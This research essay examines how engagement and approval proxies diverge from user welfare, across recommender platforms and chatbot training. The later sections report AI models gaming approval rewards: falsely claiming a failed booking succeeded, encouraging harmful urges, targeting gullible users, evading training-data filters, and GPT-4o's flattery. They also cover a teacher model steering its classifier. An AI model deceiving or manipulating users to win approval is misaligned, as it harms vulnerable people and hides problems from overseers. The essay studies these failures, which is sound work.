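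Viewers don't fill in a survey for every video, so YouTube used the responses it received to train a model that predicts how other viewers would answer. Much like a reward model, it is a proxy for survey answers, which are already a proxy for satisfaction. It may be least accurate for viewers who never answer surveys.

These accounts come from YouTube itself. They are fairly good evidence that the company found clicks and watch time inadequate, since it had little to gain from saying so, but much weaker evidence that its viewers are now more satisfied.

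Facebook announced a comparable change to its News Feed in January 2018. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote that the aim was for people to connect more with each other and spend less time consuming media in isolation. The ranking had used signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. Facebook would now also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and Mosseri wrote that it would favour those that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". A Reuters report published in Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), added that users would see less unpaid content from publishers and brands.

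Facebook had changed its stated target from consumption to connection, but it still had to judge from observable behaviour whether an interaction was meaningful. A family catching up and a family quarrelling can both produce a long comment thread, so counting comments can't distinguish them.

### Why longer visits can be worse visits

A platform can go wrong in this way even if its only goal is to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a kind host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes somebody will move the bowl.

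Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. An impulsive side continues to the next video whenever the current one appeals to it. A far-sighted side decides whether to visit the platform, but can end the visit only when the impulsive side has lost interest. They treat the far-sighted side's preferences as the user's real ones.

While the user still wants to be there, each video is worth *v* to her on average, compared with *W* for whatever else she could be doing. After each video, there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her and still cost her *W* each. But she stays for as long as each video grips her impulsive side, which happens with probability *p*. On average, then,

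videos per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches because she can't stop. If the welfare from a visit would be negative, she foresees this and stays away.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 90%, so she wants ten videos on average and gains 1 from each. The table, calculated from these formulas, shows what happens if the platform makes its videos more gripping and changes nothing else.

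| Chance that a video grips her | Videos per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The engineers see her visits almost double in length, and then she deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only *p* changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. In this example, that setting produces 20 videos per visit.

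The engineers can't tell from session length alone that she is worse off. If they had improved the videos so that she wanted 11 instead of ten, her visits would also have grown to 11 videos, but her welfare would have risen to 11 instead of falling to 9.

Gripping videos aren't always bad for her either. Suppose the average value of a video rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 100%. Her welfare then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when *p* is 68% and she watches about 12 videos. After that it falls, reaching zero at just under 30 videos. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to about 12 videos. The theoretical work on proxies describes the same rise and fall.

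The model assumes that the user predicts her own weakness correctly. Someone who kept expecting to stop after ten videos would go on visiting even when the visits made her worse off, and the engineers wouldn't even get the late warning of a deleted account.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

To measure the gap on a real platform, researchers have to ask people about the posts the platform chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveying 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter's ranking at about that time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

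Each participant installed a browser extension, which copied the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and hid them while copying. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about each of these tweets, in random order, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The comparison with the newest tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however they are ordered. If the ranked tweets are angrier than the newest ones from the same accounts, the user's choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

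The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

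The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to whether engagement is a good proxy for what people want. People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. But they were less satisfied with political tweets chosen by predicted engagement than with the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so more use went together with political tweets that people wanted less.

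Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. Each participant had rated roughly twenty tweets, and the researchers picked the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These tweets expressed less anger than Twitter's selection and showed less partisanship and political hostility overall. But the fall in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed at about the same level. Stated preference is also a proxy, because people may want to hear less from the other side whether or not that is good for them.

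The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they answered questions about every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. The study also captured each person's timeline at a single point in time, which could have made the effect of the ranking look too small. People write more of what the ranking rewards and follow accounts that it has shown them, so even the chronological timeline partly reflects the ranking.

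Some evidence suggests that a platform could show less political hostility without losing much engagement. Milli and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Piccardi and others moved tweets that were very hostile towards political opponents further down people's feeds. The participants liked and shared posts as much as before.

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap by a different method. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, asked them which values mattered to them, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

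People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and a correlation of −0.15 with the values that the ranking made more prominent. People had chosen accounts that roughly suited their values, and the ranking then favoured posts that suited them less. The second correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

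Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but their replies matched their values much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total even if every other action counted as much as a like.

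This could create a loop in which a user argues with a post, gets more posts of the same kind, and argues with those. Facebook's decision to favour posts that start conversations carries the same risk. But the data on individual behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs to be tested by experiment.

### Narrower listening on Spotify

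*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) examines whether recommendations narrow what people consume. It analyses an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, these users saw a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For some users, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on their music listening. The others saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

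Personal recommendations raised the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9%, from a low base of about 0.08. The increase came from new listeners. The number of people who played any podcast rose by 36%, while people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of each person's listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower with personal recommendations. Listeners also differed more from one another, by 6% on a separate measure. The recommendations seem to have made people's habits narrower and more individual.

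The result depends on which users are counted. Average entropy across all users rose by 21%, because people who played nothing count as zero and the personal recommendations turned more of them into listeners. The 11.5% figure compares only listeners, but the two groups of listeners may have been different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either set of recommendations. The estimate was a drop in entropy of about 0.1 bits.

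Part of the fall could also be because the recommended podcasts had fewer category tags. If a podcast has four tags, Holtz and colleagues count a quarter of each play towards each category, so someone who plays only that podcast has an entropy of 2 bits. They say they can't tell how much of the fall this explains.

The recommendations may have affected what people looked for on their own. Entropy was also 3.3% lower for podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app, where Spotify hadn't changed anything. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. The follow-up isn't a clean test, because Spotify gave everyone the personal recommendations in late May, but a lasting change in taste should still have been visible for longer.

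Other experiments have had different results. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Claussen and others in which personalisation narrowed what individuals read in online news, and one by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left the variety of individuals' purchases unchanged or slightly increased it. The studies may not contradict each other, because their algorithms, products and measures of variety all differed.

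Narrowing what people listen to might also be bad for business. An earlier study of Spotify, by Anderson and others, found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety keeps them there, a company that maximises podcast plays over two weeks could lose customers later. But the study only observed people's habits, and people who like variety may simply be more loyal.

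### Feeds and political opinions

Most experiments on whether recommendations change people's minds are about politics. The popular fear is that YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos, and it is easier to check what YouTube recommends than what people come to believe. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos matching each account's apparent politics. As the accounts followed successive recommendations, the videos didn't become meaningfully more extreme in ideology, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so this kind of audit can't show whether the recommendations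 affect viewers.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments on how recommendations affect people, with 8,883 participants in total. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. Three of the experiments studied *filter bubbles*, in which people mostly see material that agrees with what they have already watched.

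Participants in these three experiments watched up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next one from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video they had just seen in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants reported their opinions a week before and immediately afterwards.

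The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with balanced recommendations, about the difference expected if they had clicked at random on the options shown. Liberals chose them 6 points more often. In one experiment, moderates whose first video was liberal also stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations, while in another, moderates whose first video was conservative left 4.9 minutes sooner.

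Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their experiments were large enough to reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. A difference of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on each five-point question. Nearly all the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives ended up 0.03 further to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further to the right.

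The method could detect persuasion when it happened. Moderates' opinions responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, and some of the estimated effects were two or three times the smallest effect of slanted recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect.

The fourth experiment tested *rabbit holes*, sequences of videos that become more extreme. Participants couldn't choose their videos, which made the treatment stronger but less realistic. Liu and colleagues again found no substantial effect on opinions.

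Experiments on real platforms have also found little change. Andrew Guess, one of Liu's co-authors, led a 2023 study of how the ranking of Facebook and Instagram feeds affects *affective polarisation*, people's attachment to their own party and dislike of the other. Milli and colleagues report that the researchers found no significant effect when they measured it between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Liu and colleagues describe another experiment, with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

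Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments have found harmful polarisation and others have found none, and that one suggested shielding people from opposing views might prevent a backlash. Participants in the Twitter audit felt worse about their opponents straight after reading the ranked tweets. This could be compatible with the null result from Facebook and Instagram if such feelings fade within days, or if the two companies' rankings have different effects.

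### What a null result can exclude

A null result from a large experiment is evidence about the average participant. If 23 minutes of slanted recommendations typically moved people a tenth of the way across the opinion scale, Liu and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it. Their results are hard to reconcile with claims that YouTube quickly radicalises large numbers of its viewers.

An average can hide a large effect on a small share of people. Suppose slanted recommendations move one viewer in fifty halfway across the scale and leave everyone else unchanged. The average shift would be only 0.01, too small for these experiments to detect reliably. On a platform with two billion users, one in fifty is 40 million people.

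Small effects might also add up. If each session moved someone by 0.005 and none of the change wore off, 60 sessions would move them by 0.3. If most of the change wore off overnight, they would hardly move. A one-session experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The Facebook and Instagram study is better evidence against rapid accumulation because it lasted up to three months, but it can't rule out a change that takes years.

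Many people in these experiments had already used such platforms for a long time. If a ranked feed changed someone's opinions in her first year on a platform, taking it away for a few weeks in her tenth might not change them back. The experiment would then find no difference between her and someone who kept the feed, even though the feed had influenced both.

Milli and colleagues also point out that a ranking can change what politicians, journalists and ordinary users choose to post, which affects everyone on the platform. An experiment that gives some users a different feed can't measure this effect, because both groups see posts drawn from the same supply.

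### Have platforms made people more predictable?

Opinions about gun control are only loosely related to the kind of steering that lowers prediction loss. A service could make someone a very predictable viewer of cooking videos without changing her politics, and the political experiments would show no effect. A person's opinions may also shift without making her any easier to predict.

None of the field studies described here shows a platform lowering its prediction loss by making its users more predictable. The Spotify experiment comes closest, because the entropy of people's listening fell. But Spotify chose all the recommendations beforehand and didn't update them, so its software couldn't learn from any influence it had during the experiment. Holtz and colleagues also don't report how accurately the software predicted what people would play before or after their listening narrowed.

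Even a recorded fall in prediction loss would be hard to interpret, because people can choose only from what they are shown. Someone who is shown ten crime podcasts will probably play a crime podcast, so her choice will be easy to predict. If she returns to her old mix of podcasts as soon as the selection changes, as many of the Spotify listeners may have done, the service has narrowed her options without changing her tastes.

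## What happens when a conversational model is rewarded for knowing or pleasing its user?

A recommender chooses from existing items, but a chatbot writes its own material and can ask its user questions. This makes it better able to find out what the user wants, and also to persuade them to want something else. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots with an extra reward for improving a running guess about who the user is. Some versions of that reward measured only how certain the guess was.

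Developers usually score a training conversation once, at the end, so the model gets little guidance about which early questions were worth asking. Training data also tends to contain more of some kinds of user than others, and a model can score fairly well by suiting the majority and ignoring everyone else. Researchers tried rewarding the model after every exchange because this could encourage it to find out which kind of user it has.

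### The teacher and the simulated student

The main experiment used four language models. The model being trained played a teacher, and a second model, which stayed fixed, played the student. A third, the reward model, scored each finished conversation. The fourth, a classifier, read the conversation after each exchange and assigned a probability to each learning style the student might have.

The lessons came from an existing dataset of simulated teaching, in which students preferred different ways of learning, such as stories or hands-on activities. Each student's style was fixed from the start, and the teacher had to work it out from the conversation.

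Wan and colleagues found that even without a curiosity reward, a teacher trained only on the final score settled on a "role-playing video", a blend that wasn't one of the real learning styles. It earned a spuriously high score because the reward model took no account of the student's style.

They tried several curiosity rewards. In the table, *b* and *b′* are the classifier's probabilities before and after an exchange, *u* is the student's true style, and H is entropy. The formulas leave out constants and any discount on later rewards.

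| Reward for each exchange | Formula | Checked against the true style? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *b′*(*u*) | Yes |
| Accuracy gain | *b′*(*u*) − *b*(*u*) | Yes |
| Log-accuracy gain | log *b′*(*u*) − log *b*(*u*) | Yes |
| Certainty | −H(*b′*) | No |
| Certainty gain | H(*b*) − H(*b′*) | No |
| Information gain | Σ *b′* log(*b′*/*b*), a KL divergence | No |

The top three rewards are *grounded*, meaning they depend on the true answer. The other three are *ungrounded*. They depend only on the classifier's output, so false certainty earns as much reward as justified certainty.

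Two imaginary teachers show how much this matters. Suppose the two learning styles are equally common and the classifier starts at 50/50. One teacher asks a good question, and the classifier is then 90% sure of a student's style and right 90% of the time. The other asks nothing and talks about hands-on activities until the classifier is 95% sure that each student is a hands-on learner. Their average rewards, calculated for illustration, are as follows.

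| Teacher | Certainty gain (bits) | Accuracy gain | Log-accuracy gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Presses one style on everyone | 0.71 | 0 | −1.20 |

The certainty reward is higher for the teacher who learned nothing. Both grounded rewards are higher for the teacher who asked, and the logarithmic reward penalises the other teacher especially heavily because, for half of the students, the classifier gives their true style a probability of only 5%. For the teacher who asks, certainty gain and log-accuracy gain are equal because the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

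Information gain also rewards any change of belief, including a change for the worse, because KL divergence is never negative. Moving the classifier from 50% to 95% sure of one style earns 0.71 bits, but moving it from 95% sure of one style to 95% sure of the other earns 3.8 bits. A teacher could collect the larger reward repeatedly by making the student appear to switch styles every few minutes.

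### Better personalisation, worse conversations

Wan and colleagues compared the trained teachers by having Gemini, Google's language model, judge pairs of conversations. It separately judged how well the teaching suited the student's true preference and how good the conversation was overall.

All the grounded rewards improved personalisation. But in the July 2025 revision of the paper, the teacher trained with the accuracy-gain reward had a win rate of 57.28% on personalisation and only 28.16% on quality, where 50% would be even. The log-accuracy reward avoided this drop in quality. Wan and colleagues report that Gemini rated its conversations higher in quality than those of the ordinary teacher and of every other curiosity reward. Whether the method maintains conversation quality, as the abstract claims, therefore depends on the reward.

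Even a grounded reward is a proxy, because it measures whether the classifier has identified the student, not whether she learned anything. A teacher could score well by questioning her about her preferences until the classifier was sure and then giving a dull lesson.

Rewarding the level of accuracy, rather than the gain, made conversations longer. When a developer rewards gains, the rewards over a conversation add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so with two equally likely styles the total can't exceed 0.5, however long the conversation lasts. If the developer rewards the level instead, the teacher receives more reward for every further exchange, even after the classifier has identified the student. The teacher therefore has an incentive to prolong the conversation, which is a small-scale version of the watch-time problem.

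The ungrounded rewards caused the more serious failure. Under the entropy-based rewards, the teacher did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one example, a student said she preferred storytelling, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They think the teacher was in effect leading the classifier to label the student as one particular type, whatever type she really was.

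Breaking performance down by student type reveals when a teacher treats every student the same way. A teacher that uses hands-on activities with everyone will suit about half of an evenly mixed class, so its average over the whole class could look like mediocre personalisation.

It isn't clear whether the teacher changed the student's style or only the classifier's prediction of it. The label for her true style never changed, so the experiment counts any apparent change as an error. With a real person, it would be harder to tell a real change from an error. Someone who goes along with hands-on activities for half an hour may just be polite, or may have discovered she likes them.

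### Why a theorem about optimal behaviour didn't prevent this

Three of the rewards (accuracy gain, log-accuracy gain and certainty gain) are examples of *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives each state a number, its *potential*, then rewards the learner for increases in potential and penalises it for decreases. A walker who earned a pound for every metre climbed and paid a pound for every metre descended would gain nothing by walking a loop back to the start. Wan and colleagues use a theorem from Eck and others (2013) that applies this to beliefs and shows that adding a reward of this form does not change which policy is best.

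The theorem covers certainty gain, yet that reward failed with one of the two types of student. The plain certainty reward and information gain also failed, which is no surprise because the theorem doesn't cover them.

The classifier is an obvious possible source of error. An ideal Bayesian observer, who updates probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants, would learn about the student only from what she said, because the teacher knows no more about her than the observer does. But a language model given the same transcript may well treat a long stretch of talk about building things as a sign that the student likes building things. An ideal observer's beliefs also can't be moved in a predictable direction on average, which provides a test for this kind of failure.

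This explains how the teacher could earn the reward without learning anything, but not why the theorem failed to help. The theorem applies even if the classifier is bad, because a potential can be any function of the conversation so far. Similarly, the walker's round trip earns nothing even if the altimeter is wrong, as long as it always gives the same reading in the same place.

The main reward explains the result better. The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves whichever policy scores highest on the main reward, and here that reward didn't depend on the student's style. If pressing hands-on activities on everybody scored as well as adapting to each student, the theorem gave no reason to expect the model to adapt.

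Wan and colleagues also tested a task in which the main reward did depend on the user. The model played a health adviser that questioned a simulated client and then recommended an exercise strategy, earning the main reward only if the strategy was the right one for the client's profile. It succeeded 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and up to 87.5% with a curiosity reward. Wan and colleagues suggest that the model trained without the curiosity reward had memorised links between superficial details and strategies, while the curiosity reward taught the model to ask questions that told clients apart. An adviser that persuaded every client to accept the same strategy would have been wrong for most clients with a different profile. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the main reward.

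Imperfect training probably also played a part. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and real training stops well short of that. Wan and colleagues expect shaping to help by making a good policy easier to learn, not by changing which policy is best. But an extra reward can also make a bad policy easier to learn. If training had been perfect and the main reward had ranked one policy above all others, the accuracy-gain reward couldn't have improved personalisation either.

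The theorem also needs an extra condition when applied to conversations, because they end. Over a whole conversation, the rewards for certainty gain add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The guarantee holds exactly only if the final potential is the same however the conversation went, which the designer can ensure, for instance, by subtracting the total of these rewards at the end. If the designer doesn't subtract it, the total acts as a bonus for finishing with a confident classifier, which can change which policy is best.

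The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed. The students, classifier, reward model and judge were also all language models, and a simulated student can't get annoyed and stop attending. The experiment does establish that a reward for certainty can produce steering in a conversation without anyone intending it, and that checking the same guess against the truth largely removed the problem. A company has no true label for a real user, so it would have to base its reward on something the user says or does.

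### Approval as the proxy

Developers of commercial chatbots have a cheaper signal. Users already click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under some answers, which costs the company nothing. The weakness of this feedback is that it can reward *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a company repeatedly trains a model on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version and gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of what users liked and less of what they disliked. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

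| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Her good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
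| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The model usually behaved well at the start, but it sometimes gave bad advice in the third situation and was already fairly sycophantic about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training.

None of this required long-term planning, since each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. In the booking example, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so a false claim of success earned an immediate thumbs up. She would find out at the airport, well after giving her feedback.

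Williams and colleagues wrote simulated users who reward bad behaviour, so their finding that bad behaviour was rewarded is partly a product of the setup. They concede that the third situation is unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out well for the user in the short run. But the result wasn't guaranteed. The model had been trained not to do these things, and the method still discovered them, although it could do so only if the model happened to produce a slightly worse answer that users slightly preferred.

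### Two users in a hundred

Most people presumably don't want a chatbot to encourage them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with a mix of users, some of whom were "gameable", meaning a harmful answer could win their approval, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The model learned to tell them apart and to save the harmful answers for the gameable users, even when they made up only 2% of the total.

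A company could easily miss this harm while user satisfaction goes up. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random will see none about 13% of the time, and will otherwise usually see one or two that look like flukes.

The targeting was probably easier here than it would be with real users. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the users' backgrounds and told it to hint that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. A chatbot doesn't usually get such a description of a real person, though one that remembers months of conversations might have something close to it.

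The result also complicates the idea that understanding people better fixes a bad proxy. The model correctly inferred which users were vulnerable, and it served them worse because the inference was correct. The same inference would have raised its score on a measure of how well it knew its users.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, so it made the model look safer than it was. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the trained model then learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

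The trained models also had a private space in which to reason before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often it justified whatever the training had rewarded. A reader would have been more likely to find a sincere-sounding argument that the user needed encouragement than a confession.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar, though much milder, happened to real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

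OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reports that the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so generally.

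Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the existing model, looking at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. Those users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody could quantify their concern, and OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable results. It now calls this the wrong decision.

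The trial with users couldn't have settled the question, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether by being useful or by being agreeable. The testers' unease was valuable because nobody had trained the model on it. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

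OpenAI's sycophancy episode is the best-documented case of an approval proxy failing in a widely used chatbot, but OpenAI is describing its own mistake and presents the causes as an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to see whether the sycophancy went away, or say how many people acted on bad advice. The episode is good evidence that a model can pass a user trial while becoming worse in ways its makers care about, but weaker evidence that this feedback was the main cause.

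OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

### What agreement does to people

Sycophancy might be harmless if people enjoyed it and behaved as before. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested this with participants who considered conflicts with other people and received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic responses from an AI. One experiment also varied how human-like the responses were. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on the rating scales. The figures for the human-like version are sums of the study's estimates.

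| Outcome | Less human-like AI | More human-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.12 | +2.00 |
| Likelihood of trying to repair the relationship | −1.43 | −1.52 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.62 | +0.23 |

Participants who got the sycophantic responses were more certain they were right and less willing to reconcile with the other person. They also rated the responses more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A company that selected models by ratings or return visits would therefore have picked the one that left people less willing to reconcile.

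Sycophancy increased people's wish to return much less when the AI was more human-like, but it had almost the same effects on their belief that they were right and their willingness to repair the relationship. The size of the gain in approval is therefore a poor guide to the size of the harm. The estimate of the difference in people's wish to return is fairly imprecise, so it should be treated with caution.

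In another experiment, where participants discussed a conflict with a model, the effects were smaller but in the same direction. Sycophancy raised participants' belief that they were in the right by about 1 point and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. Controlling for the type of conflict barely changed either figure.

This study used real people, which the experiments of Wan and of Williams did not, but it measured what they intended to do, not what they did. Someone who says she won't apologise may do so the next morning. Some participants may also have been in the right, and a model that urged them to make peace might have served them no better. To tell good support from flattery, a researcher would need to know who was at fault, and the person asking for advice is seldom neutral about that.

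## How can the gap between proxy and target be detected?

Engineers usually judge a predictive system by its accuracy and its *calibration*, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Checking calibration can expose false certainty, but only if the company eventually learns the truth. Even then, a service can be accurate and perfectly calibrated because it has made its readers predictable or lost the unpredictable ones.

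### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A company could test calibration more strictly by checking it separately for younger readers, for match days, or for forecasts between 60% and 70%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even a very strict version of this test guarantees little.

Write *x* for what the service knows about a reader, *p* for its forecast and *y* for the outcome, 1 or 0. A test is a function *c*(*x*, *p*), and the forecaster passes if the average of

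*c*(*x*, *p*) × (*y* − *p*)

is close to zero. If *c* is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. If *c* is 1 on match days and 0 otherwise, it makes the same comparison for match days only. A forecaster that passes a whole collection of such tests is *multicalibrated*.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass many rich collections of tests however people react to its forecasts, even if a small change in a forecast abruptly changes their reaction. The method uses algorithms that keep their errors balanced even when an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The service runs such an algorithm on *n* readers, keeps every forecasting rule it used, and picks one of those rules at random for each new forecast. The remaining imbalance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many readers. The real outcomes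 then look like random draws from the service's own forecasts on every test in the collection, so someone studying the data might conclude that the forecasts weren't influencing anybody.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a reader's probability of picking news is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one percentage point below it when the forecast is higher.

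| Forecast | She picks news | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Just over 50% | Just over 49% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

No single forecast is exactly right, but the service can choose at random between 50% and a forecast slightly above it, so that its errors of plus and minus one point cancel. A test detects these errors only if it treats the two forecasts differently. If *c* changes continuously with the forecast, the service can pass by moving its two forecasts close enough together. A test with a sudden jump between them would still detect the errors, so the result doesn't cover every test.

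The squared error is about 0.25, which is also the variance of her choices, so the forecasts explain none of that variance. No other forecast would have had a larger error, and a forecast of 0% or 100% would have had an error of only 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer people as well as match what they do. That follows if the aim is a low error, but the example also shows that a low error doesn't mean the reader is well served. Every forecast from 0 to 100% comes true to within a percentage point. A service that forecasts a 0% chance of her reading news turns her into a sports reader, one that forecasts 100% turns her into a news reader, and both get the same excellent score. Neither calibration nor squared error can show what she would have read if nobody had tried to predict it.

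Refitting the model on fresh data doesn't help either, because a performatively stable model passes that test by definition.

### Readers the system leaves alone

A company can find out more by withholding a new model from some subscribers. It randomly assigns most new subscribers to the new model and the rest to a *holdout* group that stays on the old one. The groups differ at first only by chance, so later differences between them are probably due to the new model. New subscribers are better for this than existing ones, whom earlier versions may already have changed.

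The experiment can separate the learning and steering parts of the performative risk if engineers also use the new model to forecast the holdout readers' choices, without acting on those forecasts. In this invented example, holdout readers pick news 70% of the time and the new model's readers pick it 80% of the time.

| Forecasts | Tested on | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 60% news | Holdout readers | 0.912 |
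| New model, 80% news | Holdout readers | 0.922 |
| New model, 80% news | Its own readers | 0.722 |

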